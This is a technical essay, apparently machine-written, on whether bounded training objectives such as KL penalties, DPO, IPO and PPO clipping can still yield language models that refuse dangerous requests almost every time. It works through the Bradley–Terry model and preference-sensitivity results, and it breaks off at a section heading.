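# What bounded and clipped training objectives give up: whether limits on preference strength rule out near-absolute refusals

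## How training makes a model favour one response over another

Companies build a large language model in two broad stages. They first train it to predict the text in a very large collection of writing. They then adjust it using feedback from people, or from AI models standing in for people, so that it more often gives the kinds of answers that were rated higher. The usual name for the second stage is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), though some popular methods for it no longer use reinforcement learning. Refusals come largely from this stage. A chatbot declines to help someone make a nerve agent, for example, mostly because earlier feedback favoured declining.

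Most of these methods limit how far or how hard the feedback can push the model, because unlimited pressure makes training unstable. But if training can never push a preference very far, it might be unable to produce a model that refuses dangerous requests practically every time. Whether it can depends on exactly what the limits restrict and how strong a preference such consistent refusal requires.

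### Policies, preference pairs and scores

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and at each position it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025, *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*). The model can therefore be treated as a policy, or a probability distribution over responses y to a prompt x, written π(y|x). Preference training moves probability from some responses to others.

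Preference training starts from a model that developers have already tuned on examples of good answers. A frozen copy of that model usually serves as the reference policy, πref. The data are preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt x, a response y_w that a rater chose and a response y_l that the rater rejected. For a dangerous prompt, y_w might be a refusal and y_l a set of instructions.

A pair shows which response won and nothing about the size of the win. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, supplies the missing part by assumption. It gives every response a score r(x, y) and makes the chance that a rater picks one response over another depend only on the difference in their scores:

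P(y_w beats y_l) = σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The sigmoid function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 4.6 gives 99%, but no finite gap gives 100%. Xu and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment*, call preferences with probabilities close to 0 or 1 "dominant". A rule such as "always refuse this" is among the most dominant preferences possible.

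In practice the scores come from a reward model, a second network that developers train on the pairs. Training lowers the average of −log σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) ), which raises the winners' scores relative to the losers'. A single score means nothing by itself, because adding the same amount to the score of every response to a prompt leaves the predicted preferences unchanged. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) prove in *Direct Preference Optimization* that it also leaves the best policy under the penalised objective below unchanged.

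### The penalised objective and its solution

Developers could now train the policy simply to earn the highest average score. They add a brake, because a reward model is reliable only on text similar to what it saw in training, and a policy free to wander would settle on whatever odd text happened to score best. The standard objective therefore charges the policy for leaving the reference policy:

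maximise E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ πref)

Here E is an average over prompts and over responses sampled from the policy. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log( π(y|x) / πref(y|x) ) over those responses. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as the policy puts more probability on responses that the reference policy rarely gives. The positive number β scales the KL penalty, so a small β penalises departures from the reference policy only lightly.

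If training could set every probability freely, the best policy would be

π*(y|x) = πref(y|x) · exp( r(x, y)/β ) / Z(x)

where Z(x) adds up the numerator over all possible responses, so that the probabilities sum to one. The proof is short. Dividing the objective by −β turns it into a minimisation of the average of log(π/πref) − r/β. Moving r/β inside the logarithm leaves KL(π ‖ π*) − log Z(x). The policy has no influence on Z(x), and a KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero exactly when the two distributions are the same.

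For any two responses a and b to the same prompt, Z(x) cancels from their ratio:

log[ π*(a|x) / π*(b|x) ] = log[ πref(a|x) / πref(b|x) ] + ( r(x, a) − r(x, b) ) / β

The final preference, measured in log-odds, is the starting preference plus the score gap divided by β. If β is 0.1, a score gap of 1 adds 10 to the log-odds, which multiplies the odds by about 22,000. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a gap of 1 corresponds to only 73% of raters choosing a. So a fairly divided human preference can become an overwhelming one in the policy, at least at the optimum, which real training runs may never reach.

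Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, consider the case where raters always prefer a to b. The Bradley–Terry model then requires an infinite score gap, and the solution gives b a probability of zero however large β is, so β no longer restrains the model. They count this as a fault because unanimity in a small sample is weak evidence. Three raters who each have an 80% chance of preferring a will all choose it about half the time. The objection is fair for most pairs of answers, but if b is a recipe for a nerve agent, a probability of zero is roughly what a developer would want.

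### Two ways to get there: PPO and DPO

Computing the solution directly is infeasible because Z(x) sums over every possible response. The older method approximates it by trial and error, usually with proximal policy optimisation (PPO). The policy generates responses to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and the training code subtracts the KL penalty from each score. Another network, the critic, estimates the expected score, and the advantage is the score minus that estimate. An update makes the tokens of better-than-expected responses more probable and those of worse ones less probable, while a clipping rule keeps each round of updates small. The policy then generates a new batch of responses. Liu and colleagues note that the critic needs extra memory and computation, which is why some later algorithms omit it. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still presents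 the sequence of preference pairs, reward model and PPO as canonical.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, skips both the separate reward model and the trial and error. It turns the solution round, so that the policy expresses the score:

r(x, y) = β · log( π*(y|x) / πref(y|x) ) + β · log Z(x)

Put this into the Bradley–Terry formula and the awkward term β · log Z(x) disappears, because it is the same for both responses. The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) works through this algebra line by line. What remains is a loss that training can apply to the policy itself, averaged over the pairs:

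L_DPO = −log σ( β · log[ π(y_w|x) / πref(y_w|x) ] − β · log[ π(y_l|x) / πref(y_l|x) ] )

The first logarithm measures how much more probable the chosen response has become since training began, and the second does the same for the rejected response. The expression inside σ is therefore β times the shift towards y_w and away from y_l, which is zero at the start. Each training step raises the log-probability of y_w and lowers that of y_l. These changes are largest when the policy ranks the pair in the wrong order, and they shrink as it favours y_w more strongly.

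### Preference strength in nats

Log-odds are a better scale than percentages for strong preferences, because the differences of interest all lie between 99% and 100%. If a policy refuses a prompt with probability p, its log-odds of refusing are log( p / (1 − p) ), measured in nats when the logarithm is natural.

| Refusal rate | Failures | Log-odds of refusing (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 in 2 | 0 |
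| 90% | 1 in 10 | 2.2 |
| 99% | 1 in 100 | 4.6 |
| 99.99% | 1 in 10,000 | 9.2 |
| 99.9999% | 1 in 1,000,000 | 13.8 |

Each tenfold cut in the failure rate requires raising the log-odds of the preferred response by about 2.3 nats, so going from 99% to 99.99% takes about the same increase as going from 50% to 99%.

A refusal rate of exactly 100% would require infinite log-odds, which a language model cannot produce. Its last layer gives each token a finite number, and the softmax function converts these numbers into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. The exponential of a finite number is always above zero, so every token, and therefore every response, has some probability. (Some chat systems discard unlikely tokens when they sample, which can produce true zeros, but that filter is not part of the trained model.) This limit applies to both bounded and unbounded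 training, so the useful comparison is how small each makes the probability of compliance. From here on, "near-absolute refusal" means complying with a probability of about one in a million or less.

A refusal is a class of responses with thousands of possible wordings, and so is compliance. The relevant probability is therefore the total for all responses that give dangerous help. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) defines the risk of a query this way, as the probability that a judge of harm would flag a sampled answer. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses the same quantity for any behaviour of interest and calls it the elicitation probability.

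Preference pairs, by contrast, contain individual responses, and the gap between two responses can grow greatly while the overall odds of refusing barely change. Suppose a policy has 1,000 ways of complying, each with a probability of one in 100,000. Together they make up 1%, so the log-odds of refusing are 4.6. If training pushes one of them down to one in a billion, the log-probability gap between it and its paired refusal grows by 9.2 nats, but the policy still complies 0.999% of the time. Training on pairs produces reliable refusal only to the extent that making one harmful answer less likely also makes similar ones less likely.

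Errors in the reward model also limit the class total. Suppose the reference policy refuses half the time, and one in 10,000 of its responses gives harmful help that the reward model scores the same as a refusal. By the formula for π*, the odds of a refusal against one of these harmful responses stay at 5,000 to 1. The log-odds of refusing therefore cannot exceed about 8.5, even if the reward model scores every other harmful answer so low that its probability is close to zero.

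Real models do show small residues of this kind. Angell and colleagues asked five open, safety-trained models 313 harmful questions, without any trick wording, and sampled 10,000 answers to each question. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the questions when it picked its most probable token at every step, but over 10,000 samples it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. The figures for Olmo-3-7B were 0.3% and 17.9%. A question with a true failure rate of one in a million would produce at least one harmful answer in 10,000 samples only about 1% of the time, so Llama's refusals are not near-absolute on most of the 74%.

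An automatic judge marked the answers, though, and at this scale even rare errors matter. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would by itself make 63% of questions look unsafe. The low figure for Olmo suggests that this judge made such errors less often. If its error rate is about the same for every model, it wrongly flags at most two answers in 100,000, which would explain at most 18 of Llama's 74 points.

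### The argument

With these pieces in place, the worry about bounded training takes a precise form.

1. Some requests call for near-absolute refusal.
2. Near-absolute refusal needs extreme log-odds, about 13.8 nats or more.
3. Bounded training objectives cap the log-odds that a policy can reach.
4. So bounded training objectives cannot produce near-absolute refusal.

The case for premise 1 depends on scale. Angell and colleagues calculate that a model answering a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of harm, will give one harmful answer a day on average. Only a fraction of real queries are dangerous, which lowers the figure, but Jones and colleagues point out that for the gravest risks a single failure can be catastrophic.

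A developer may not need to rely on the model alone to stop dangerous requests. In a September 2026 system card, Anthropic describes separate classifiers that block some requests to its model Fable 5.1, with a safety margin so wide that they also block some harmless ones. If such a filter misses one dangerous request in 100, and its misses are independent of the model's, then the model can fail once in 10,000 times, and the requirement drops from 13.8 nats to 9.2. Independence is doubtful, because a cleverly disguised request may well get past both. Premise 1 is therefore reasonable for a small set of requests, though the exact figure is somewhat open to dispute.

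Premise 2 is arithmetic, provided one applies it to the class total and to one prompt at a time. An average over prompts can hide failures because, according to Jones and colleagues, much of the risk in deployment often comes from the few prompts most likely to elicit a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues found that even innocent rephrasings of a question could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, each worth 2.3 nats. A policy that only just reaches 13.8 nats on the wording its developers tested has no margin if another wording makes a harmful answer more likely.

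The argument depends on the remaining premise, premise 3, which has some appeal. In the formula for the best policy, a finite score gap gives a finite shift in log-odds, so any rule that bounds the scores also bounds the shift. Xu and Kankanhalli describe a related trade-off in preference models, where representing dominant preferences reduces robustness and weakening them restores some of it. They add that representing dominant preferences may suit models used only to suppress unsafe behaviour in a limited domain.

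But a cap does harm only if it is low enough. One that allows a shift of 50 nats would leave ample room for near-absolute refusal from almost any starting point. And "bounded" covers four different kinds of limit:

- A limit on one update, such as PPO's clip range, stops rewarding changes to a token's probability beyond a set ratio within a single round of training.
- A limit on the gap a loss aims for, as in the method IPO, sets a finite target margin at which the loss is smallest or stops pushing.
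- A limit on the pull of a loss, as in DPO, makes the push weaker as the preference grows without ever ending it.
- A limit on the reward forces the scores themselves into a fixed interval, by cutting them off at the ends or by passing them through a function such as the sigmoid.

These limits act on different quantities. *When Are Two RLHF Objectives the Same?* (Gaikwad, 2025) sorts 33 training objectives by their algebra. Ten of them, including DPO, are the same objective in different notation, while IPO belongs to another group. Those ten and IPO all work on a margin, the difference between the scores of two responses. PPO instead weights each sampled response by its own advantage, so a cap on the margin has no direct counterpart in PPO. Premise 3 could therefore be true of one kind of limit and false of another, and it needs a separate test for each.

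## Why strong preferences make training unstable

One explanation for the instability of training without limits on preference strength is that strong preferences themselves cause it. If so, near-absolute refusals would bring some instability under any objective, and a developer might be better off accepting weaker ones. Xu and Kankanhalli make the main theoretical case for this explanation by studying the preferences a model must infer because no rater compared the two responses.

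### How two known preferences determine a third

Suppose raters have compared response i with response k, and k with j, but never i with j. The Bradley–Terry model leaves no freedom about the missing comparison. The score gap between i and j is the gap between i and k plus the gap between k and j, so the log-odds add up:

logit(p_ij) = logit(p_ik) + logit(p_kj), where logit(p) = log( p / (1 − p) )

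Here p_ij is the probability that a rater picks i over j. If i beats k 90% of the time and k beats j 90% of the time, i must beat j 98.8% of the time.

Now let p_ik change slightly. The score gap between i and k changes 1/( p_ik(1 − p_ik) ) times as fast as p_ik does, and p_ij changes p_ij(1 − p_ij) times as fast as the score gap. Multiplying the two rates gives the sensitivity of the unseen preference to the known one:

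dp_ij / dp_ik = p_ij(1 − p_ij) / ( p_ik(1 − p_ik) )

The numerator is largest, at 1/4, when i and j tie, which happens when the two known preferences cancel (p_kj = 1 − p_ik). The worst case is therefore 1/(4p(1 − p)), where p = p_ik.

| Known preference p | Score gap (nats) | Worst-case sensitivity of the unseen preference |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 2.2 | 2.8 |
| 0.99 | 4.6 | 25 |
| 0.999 | 6.9 | 250 |
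| 0.9999 | 9.2 | 2,500 |

Xu and Kankanhalli prove that the sensitivity has no upper limit for a family of models in which the probability of a preference depends only on the score difference, rises smoothly with it, treats the two responses symmetrically and approaches 0 and 1 at the extremes. Any such curve flattens at its ends, so a tiny change in probability there corresponds to a large change in score. If the second known preference brings the total back to the steep middle of the curve, that change in score produces a large change in the probability of the unseen preference.

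The worst case requires a near-cancellation. If every combination of the two known preferences were equally likely, the sensitivity given by their formula would exceed 2 in about 7% of cases and 10 in 0.3%. Real reward models produce extreme preferences more often than that assumption implies, but how often varies widely between models. Xu and Kankanhalli ran two reward models on 8,552 pairs from a public Anthropic dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. Nvidia's 70-billion-parameter Nemotron reward model gave the chosen response a probability of 0.99 or more in 21% of the pairs, and a much smaller model from OpenAssistant did so in 2%.

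### Is the perturbation really small?

In Xu and Kankanhalli's worked example, the dataset has i beating k with probability 0.99 and k beating j with probability 0.02. Two models trained on it both learn the second probability correctly, but for the first, one learns 0.9999 and the other 0.9801. The formula then gives i a 99.5% chance of beating j in the first model and a 50.1% chance in the second. The models therefore differ by almost 50 percentage points on i against j, a comparison outside the dataset, although they differ by only about two points on i against k. (Their ICLR 2025 paper has 0.96 in place of 0.995, but their conference slides have 0.9951, which agrees with the formula.)

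One objection is that the example starts with a large error, because a move from 0.99 to 0.9999 is small only in probability. In log-odds it is 4.6 nats, compared with 0.7 nats for the other model's error. Measured in scores, the Bradley–Terry model is not sensitive, because an error of 4.6 in one gap produces an error of exactly 4.6 in the other.

The objection's arithmetic is correct, but many errors do enter training as probabilities. Suppose raters truly prefer i to k 99.99% of the time but click the wrong button on 1% of pairs. The data will then show i winning 98.99% of the time, and a preference of 9.2 nats will look like one of 4.6. Sampling error in the log-odds also grows as preferences get stronger. With n comparisons, the standard error is roughly 1/√( n·p(1 − p) ), so reducing it to 0.3 nats takes about 44 comparisons at p = 0.5, 1,100 at 0.99 and 111,000 at 0.9999.

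Optimisation errors are less symmetrical than the example suggests. If 1% of comparisons go the other way, a model that has learned a probability of 0.9801 has an average loss only 0.003 above the minimum, while a model with no preference has a loss of 0.69. Training could easily stop there. A model at 0.9999 is 0.036 above the minimum, so the loss corrects it much more strongly. That correction depends on the 1% of contrary labels and disappears when every label agrees, which is a known difficulty for DPO.

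Xu and Kankanhalli also built an example from a real reward model, Nemotron, and a prompt asking for a poison that would make someone ill. The model preferred a reply that only asked why the user wanted to know over a long harmful answer, with a probability of 0.9993. When they added a sentence to the reply in which the assistant was unsure about telling the user, the probability fell to 0.9820. Against a shorter harmful answer, the same addition lowered the probability from 0.95 to 0.44.

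The extra sentence lowered the reply's score by 3.3 points, but the comparison with the long harmful answer almost hid the drop. This is a real fault in the reward model, and win rates against terrible answers will rarely reveal it. It affects refusals less than one might expect from the 0.44. At the optimum with β = 0.1, training would shift the log-odds by 2.5 nats in favour of the short harmful answer over the hesitant reply, but by 30 nats in favour of the original reply over the same harmful answer. A refusal rate is a total over all wordings, so one high-scoring wording can keep it high if the reference policy produces that wording reasonably often.

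### The experiment with animals

Xu and Kankanhalli tested whether the sensitivity also appears in a trained language model, which is not itself a preference model. They used DPO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, on invented preferences about dogs, cats and birds. Each sample paired a question about which of two animals the model preferred with a chosen answer and a rejected answer. In each dataset, the chosen answer favored the first animal over the second in 99% of the samples comparing them. The share favoring the second over the third ranged from 0 to 1 across datasets, in steps of 0.05. No sample compared the first with the third.

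The experiment used all six orderings of the animals so that any bias already in the model would not drive the result. Each run made one pass through the data with β at 0.1 and was repeated with three random seeds. Each trained model then answered the same kind of question 200 times, and its answers were counted.

The preference for the first animal over the third swung from near 0 to near 1 after comparatively small changes in the data. Models that agreed on one of the two tested preferences could differ widely on the other. Zephyr-7B-alpha, another open model, showed the same pattern. In a control experiment where the first animal was preferred to the second only half the time, the unseen preference moved roughly in proportion to the preference between the second and third.

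Xu and Kankanhalli acknowledge that some of the large shifts fell outside the region where their theory predicts high sensitivity, and they suggest that biases in the language models and optimisation difficulties may be the causes. The mismatch matters because the predicted region is narrow. If a model reproduced the data exactly, the unseen preference would rise from 0 to 0.84 as the second preference rose from 0 to 0.05, and it would change less than proportionally once the second preference passed 0.09. Only the first two settings on their grid are below 0.09.

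DPO itself could also explain these swings. Counting answers measures the policy, whose log-odds are the score gap divided by β. With β = 0.1 and an even start, a fully trained policy would give an answer 12% of the time if the data preferred it 45% of the time, and 88% of the time if the data preferred it 55% of the time. Large swings can therefore occur without a dominant preference. The control does not rule this out, because the same amplification would affect both preferences it compares.

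The theorem applies to several responses to one prompt, but the three animal comparisons use three different questions. The DPO loss doesn't require the answers to "dog or cat?" and "cat or bird?" to be consistent, so any consistency between them comes from how the network generalises. The experiment shows that preferences outside the training data can change abruptly, but it is weaker evidence that the Bradley–Terry formula explains the changes.

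### How much of the cost is avoidable

Xu and Kankanhalli base their trade-off between robustness and dominant preferences on this sensitivity. They accept dominant preferences in a model that only suppresses unsafe behaviour in a limited domain. But they suggest that weaker preferences may suit general-purpose models, where poor robustness could cause unexpected behaviour across a wide range of unseen preferences.

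A commercial chatbot is a general-purpose model that also has to refuse a few requests almost every time, so neither description fits it well. But developers can make different choices for different prompts. In the Bradley–Terry model, the scores for one prompt don't constrain the scores for another. Strong preferences about nerve agents would therefore disturb answers about cooking only through the network's generalisation, which the theorem doesn't cover.

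One proposed remedy is to have raters rank three or more responses at a time and fit the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry to longer rankings. The sensitive region is provably smaller for the probability of a full ranking, but collecting rankings costs more. The benefit to a policy is doubtful, because Plackett–Luce still gives each response a single score, and those scores imply the same pairwise probabilities as Bradley–Terry. A policy trained on them therefore faces the same sensitivity between pairs.

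Choosing comparisons more carefully looks more promising. The steep factor in the theorem also appears in research on how much data preference learning needs. *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) explains that the error in a score is roughly the error in a preference probability divided by the slope of the sigmoid. The slope is tiny at large score gaps, so earlier guarantees required a number of samples that grew exponentially with R_max, the range of the scores. Other researchers had conjectured that this was unavoidable.

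Chen and colleagues disproved the conjecture with an algorithm called SE-POPO. They trace the problem to comparing the current policy's answers with those of a much weaker policy, such as the reference policy. The current policy wins nearly every time, even when its answers are far from the best, so the comparisons provide little information. SE-POPO trains in stages and uses the final policy from each stage as the opponent in the next. This keeps the gaps between the compared answers moderate, and the number of samples needed grows only polynomially with R_max.

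Adding intermediate responses can make a large preference gap measurable with the same number of comparisons. Suppose the true gap between a refusal and a harmful answer is 9.2 nats. In 4,000 direct comparisons, the harmful answer would win 0.4 times on average. About two-thirds of such datasets would contain no win at all and so could not determine the size of the gap. If three intermediate responses split the gap into four steps of 2.3 nats, 1,000 comparisons per step would measure the total to within about 0.2 nats. This requires that suitable intermediate responses exist and that the Bradley–Terry model holds across the whole chain of responses.

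For many purposes, which of two items scores higher matters more than the size of the gap between them, and a large gap makes their order easier to learn. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) shows that a learned score difference has the right sign whenever its error is smaller than the true difference. In the paper's simulations with 16 items, a network trained on few comparisons ranked the items more accurately when the scores were spread out evenly and the ranking was kept fixed.

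The paper identifies a second requirement, connectivity, which measures how well the compared pairs determine the score differences that matter at test time. Scaling up the true scores raises the margins but lowers the connectivity. When the scores were scaled up, choosing losing responses that restored connectivity improved accuracy.

Pukdee and colleagues found a similar pattern in real data. They trained simple reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four datasets and tested them on general instruction-following. The model trained on PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, had an average margin of 10.5 and an accuracy of 74.8%. The model trained on SHP, a set of more general comparisons, had a margin of 8.8, about 18 times the connectivity, and an accuracy of 78.4%. Pukdee and colleagues attribute the difference to the mismatch between safety comparisons and the general test. If so, the safety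 model's lower accuracy comes from poor coverage, which more varied comparisons can fix without weakening any preference.

Weak preferences cause a different kind of fragility. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* reports that removing a very small fraction of the votes can reorder the best models on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. This is presumably because the leading models are so close together that a few votes decide their order.

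A small β also eases the trade-off. It amplifies the reward model's preferences in the policy, so a developer could weaken those preferences for the sake of robustness and still aim for near-absolute refusal. For example, with β = 0.1 and a policy that starts out refusing half the time, near-absolute refusal requires a score gap of only 1.4. That gap corresponds to an 80% preference in the reward model, which is far from dominant.

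### When the best policy jumps

*The Policy Cliff* (Xingcheng Xu, 2025) moves from the step between comparisons and scores to the next one, from rewards to the best policy. Xu treats each token as an action whose value is the total reward the policy can expect after choosing it and acting optimally from then on, with each later step's reward discounted by a further factor of γ. These values are stable, since they change by at most 1/(1 − γ) times the largest change in the rewards.

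The best policy can be much less stable. If one action is strictly best in every situation, and remains so under small changes to the rewards, the policy varies continuously with them. But if two actions tie, adding a tiny amount ε to the value of one makes it the only best action, and Xu shows that changing the rewards by at most ε(1 + γ) is enough to do this. A policy that always chose the other action must then switch completely, however small ε is. A policy that chose evenly among ten tied actions would have to move 90% of its probability to the new best one.

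Such ties are common in language, where many wordings are equally good, and even more common when the reward depends only on whether the final answer is right. Some jumps are useful. Xu describes a method that gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and subtracts 0.0003 for each token by which the answer misses a requested length. Among equally correct answers, that small penalty determines which one training favors. Ties among refusals are harmless because a jump from one polite refusal to another leaves the refusal rate unchanged, but a tie between a refusal and a harmful answer is dangerous.

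Entropy regularisation prevents small changes in reward from causing abrupt changes in the best policy. It adds a bonus to the objective equal to a coefficient α times the policy's entropy, a measure of how widely the policy spreads its choices. The best policy then gives each action a probability proportional to exp(value/α). Xu proves that changing the rewards by at most δ moves at most δ/(2α(1 − γ)) of the policy's probability. However, the policy also gives some probability to inferior actions. The KL penalty has a similar effect, with β in place of α, but it pulls the policy towards the reference policy instead of an even spread.

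This bound describes the worst case, and a near-absolute refusal is far from it. With two actions, say refusing and complying, the probability of refusing is σ(value gap/α), and its slope is

dp / d(value gap) = p(1 − p) / α

The slope peaks at 1/(4α) when the two options have equal value and falls almost to zero as p approaches 0 or 1. With α = 0.1, it is 2.5 at p = 0.5, 0.1 at 0.99 and 0.001 at 0.9999. With the same α, an error that raises the value of complying by 0.1 lowers a 50% refusal rate to 27%, but raises a compliance rate of one in a million to only 2.7 in a million.

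Larger reward errors can still do damage. An error of 1 can weaken the preference for refusing by 10 nats, which would raise the failure rate from one in a million to about one in 50. A policy that started at 30 nats would still have 20 left and would fail about twice in a billion. Preference strength beyond the 13.8 nats needed for a one-in-a-million failure rate therefore protects against reward errors, which is a reason to want strong preferences for the most dangerous requests.

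### Where the instability sits

Strong preferences are the most fragile in one result and the most stable in the other because the two results describe opposite directions of the same conversion between probability and score. The slope of the score with respect to the probability p is 1/(p(1 − p)), which is steepest when p is near 0 or 1. At those extremes, a small change in probability changes the score a lot, so a change in score has little effect on the probability.

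Training goes in both directions, from the probability p in the comparison data to a score and then to the policy's probability q of choosing one response over another. If the score gap behind q depends on p, the combined sensitivity is

dq / dp = q(1 − q) / ( β · p(1 − p) )

With p = 0.99 and β = 0.1, if the policy starts from even odds, its optimal log-odds are about 46 nats for a pair that raters compared. There q(1 − q) is almost zero, so small errors in the data have no visible effect. For an unseen pair whose gaps cancel, q is 0.5 and the sensitivity is about 250. The instability therefore affects near-ties that the model infers from strong preferences, such as a choice between a refusal and a partly helpful answer that raters never compared. Having raters compare those pairs directly would address this instability.

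Xingcheng Xu reports an experiment that fits this account. It used a 72-billion-parameter model that handles images and text, with separate reward models for safety, human values and general prompts. Two training runs differed only in a slight change to the safety reward model, but the resulting models scored very differently on several safety and human-values benchmarks. A third run kept the original reward models but left out about 200 prompts that annotators had found hard to classify as unsafe or normal, and its results also differed considerably.

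Those 200 prompts lie on the boundary where the slope is greatest. But it is unclear how large the "slight" modification was in units of reward, and benchmark averages do not show whether clear-cut refusals changed at all. Xu also notes that the theory describes the ideal policy and leaves out the constant noise of algorithms such as PPO, whose estimates of expected reward can become unstable when rewards are large.

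## Clipping in PPO: a limit on each update

PPO limits how much one round of training changes the policy. In each round, the training code takes several gradient steps on the same batch of responses. Reusing a batch saves computation, but each step takes the policy further from the version that wrote the responses, so the responses become a poorer guide to which changes would help. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues introduced PPO in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) after finding that repeated steps on one batch, without a limit, often changed the policy destructively.

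### The clipped objective

For each token in a sampled response, PPO computes the probability ratio

ρ = π(token) / π_old(token)

where π is the current policy and π_old is the policy that generated the batch. Both probabilities depend on the prompt and on the tokens that came before. Training then maximises

E[ min( ρ·A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A ) ]

Here A is the advantage, positive for better-than-expected responses and negative for worse ones. The clip function replaces a ratio outside the clip range with the nearest end of the range. Schulman and colleagues suggest ε = 0.2, which gives a range from 0.8 to 1.2. There are four cases:

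| Advantage | Probability ratio | Effect of the gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 1 + ε or less | Raises the token's probability |
| Positive | Above 1 + ε | None |
| Negative | 1 − ε or more | Lowers the token's probability |
| Negative | Below 1 − ε | None |

Suppose a token with an advantage of 1 has reached a ratio of 1.3. The first term in the minimum is 1.3 and the second, clipped term is 1.2. The minimum is 1.2 and stays there if the ratio rises further, so the gradient is zero. With an advantage of −1 at the same ratio, the two terms are −1.3 and −1.2. The minimum is −1.3, which still depends on the ratio, so training continues to lower the token's probability. Clipping therefore removes the gradient only when the ratio is already outside the clipping range and the update would move it further out.

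At the first gradient step of a round, the two policies are identical, so every ratio is 1 and clipping has no effect. Clipping therefore does nothing if training takes only one step per batch, as Çağatan, Akgün and colleagues (2026) point out in *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models*. In practice, the ratios can differ from 1 even at the first step. Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) explain in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* that the software that generates responses and the software that trains the model can compute slightly different probabilities from the same weights.

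Some limit seems necessary. Schulman and colleagues compared several objectives on seven simulated robotics tasks, using a scale on which a random policy scores 0 and the best result scores 1. PPO averaged 0.82 with ε = 0.2, while the same objective without clipping averaged −0.39, largely because of a very bad result on one task. Qi and colleagues found something similar when they trained a language model with 1.5 billion parameters on 1,460 maths problems. The model could already solve these problems, so a sound method should have approached a perfect score. Two methods that put no limit on policy changes collapsed, despite a very low learning rate.

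### What clipping leaves unbounded

The ratio compares the policy with its previous version. When a round ends, the updated policy becomes the new π_old and every ratio returns to 1. The clipped objective does not include the reference policy, so only the separate KL penalty keeps the policy close to it. *DAPO* (2025), which describes a ByteDance and Tsinghua University system for training reasoning models, keeps clipping but drops the KL penalty because a reasoning model may need to move far from where it started.

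Even within a round, clipping does not strictly limit how far the policy can move. *Simple Policy Optimization* (2024) describes the aim of clipping as removing the incentive to push the current policy away from the old one. A large gradient step can still carry a token's ratio outside the clipping range. Once the ratio is outside, that token contributes no gradient, but steps taken for other tokens change the same network weights and can move the ratio further. Çağatan and colleagues cite Wang and colleagues (2020), who showed that clipping does not bound the KL divergence between successive policies.

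A quadratic penalty does pull the ratio back. *Simple Policy Optimization* introduced it for simulated environments, and Çağatan and colleagues adapted it to language models. For each token, they maximise

ρ·A − ( |A| / 2ε ) · (ρ − 1)²

For a positive advantage, the penalized objective is largest at ρ = 1 + ε. Beyond that point, its gradient changes sign and lowers the ratio again. But the penalty measures distance from the previous round's policy, so it also resets every round.

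Clipping also leaves the stationary points of training unchanged. Schulman and colleagues note that the clipped and unclipped objectives agree to first order at π_old, so neither one moves a policy that is already optimal under the penalised objective. The optimal log-odds therefore depend on the score gap and β, but not on ε.

### Counting the rounds

Consider an idealised case in which the first token of an answer decides whether the policy refuses or complies, and each round takes that token's probability exactly to the edge of the clip range. With ε = 0.2, a round can multiply the probability of complying by 0.8. If the policy complies half the time at the start, its probability of complying after n rounds is

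0.5 × 0.8ⁿ

The probability of complying falls below one in a million after 59 rounds. Each round adds at least 0.22 nats to the log-odds of refusing, and the rule sets no point at which this stops. Changing the clip range changes only the speed. Falling below one in a million takes 125 rounds with ε = 0.1 and 37 with ε = 0.3.

A policy that almost never refuses needs more rounds. If the token that begins a refusal has a probability of 0.0001, and each round can multiply it by 1.2, it passes 0.5 after 47 rounds. With an upper limit of 1.28, it takes 35 rounds.

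Real training runs are longer than that. In *BandPO*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models on maths problems for 500 or 800 rounds. At 0.22 nats a round, 500 rounds would allow a shift of more than 110 nats, about eight times what near-absolute refusal requires from an even start.

Progress on a particular dangerous request may be much slower than in the idealised count. Few rounds will contain that request, so most of the change must come from training on similar ones, and harmful outputs eventually become too rare to appear in the samples. Clipping causes neither problem, since both would also occur with an unclipped objective.

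In other respects, the idealised count overstates the restriction. Ratios can overshoot the limit, and the upper limit does not restrict a token that is already likely. As *DAPO* points out, a ratio limit of 1.2 would let a token with a probability of 0.9 rise to 1.08. Since no probability can exceed 1, clipping never stops the token from rising to 0.999. If that token begins a refusal, the probability of complying can fall a hundredfold in one round.

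The limit also applies to each token separately, and the ratios multiply across an answer. If each of the 50 tokens in a harmful answer falls to 0.8 of its old probability, the answer becomes about 70,000 times less likely, a change of 11 nats in one round. The total probability of complying may fall much less, since some of the lost probability can shift to other harmful wordings.

Premise 3 is therefore false of PPO's clipping, which limits how fast a preference can grow. A developer who wants a stronger preference can train for longer.

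### Rare tokens rise slowly

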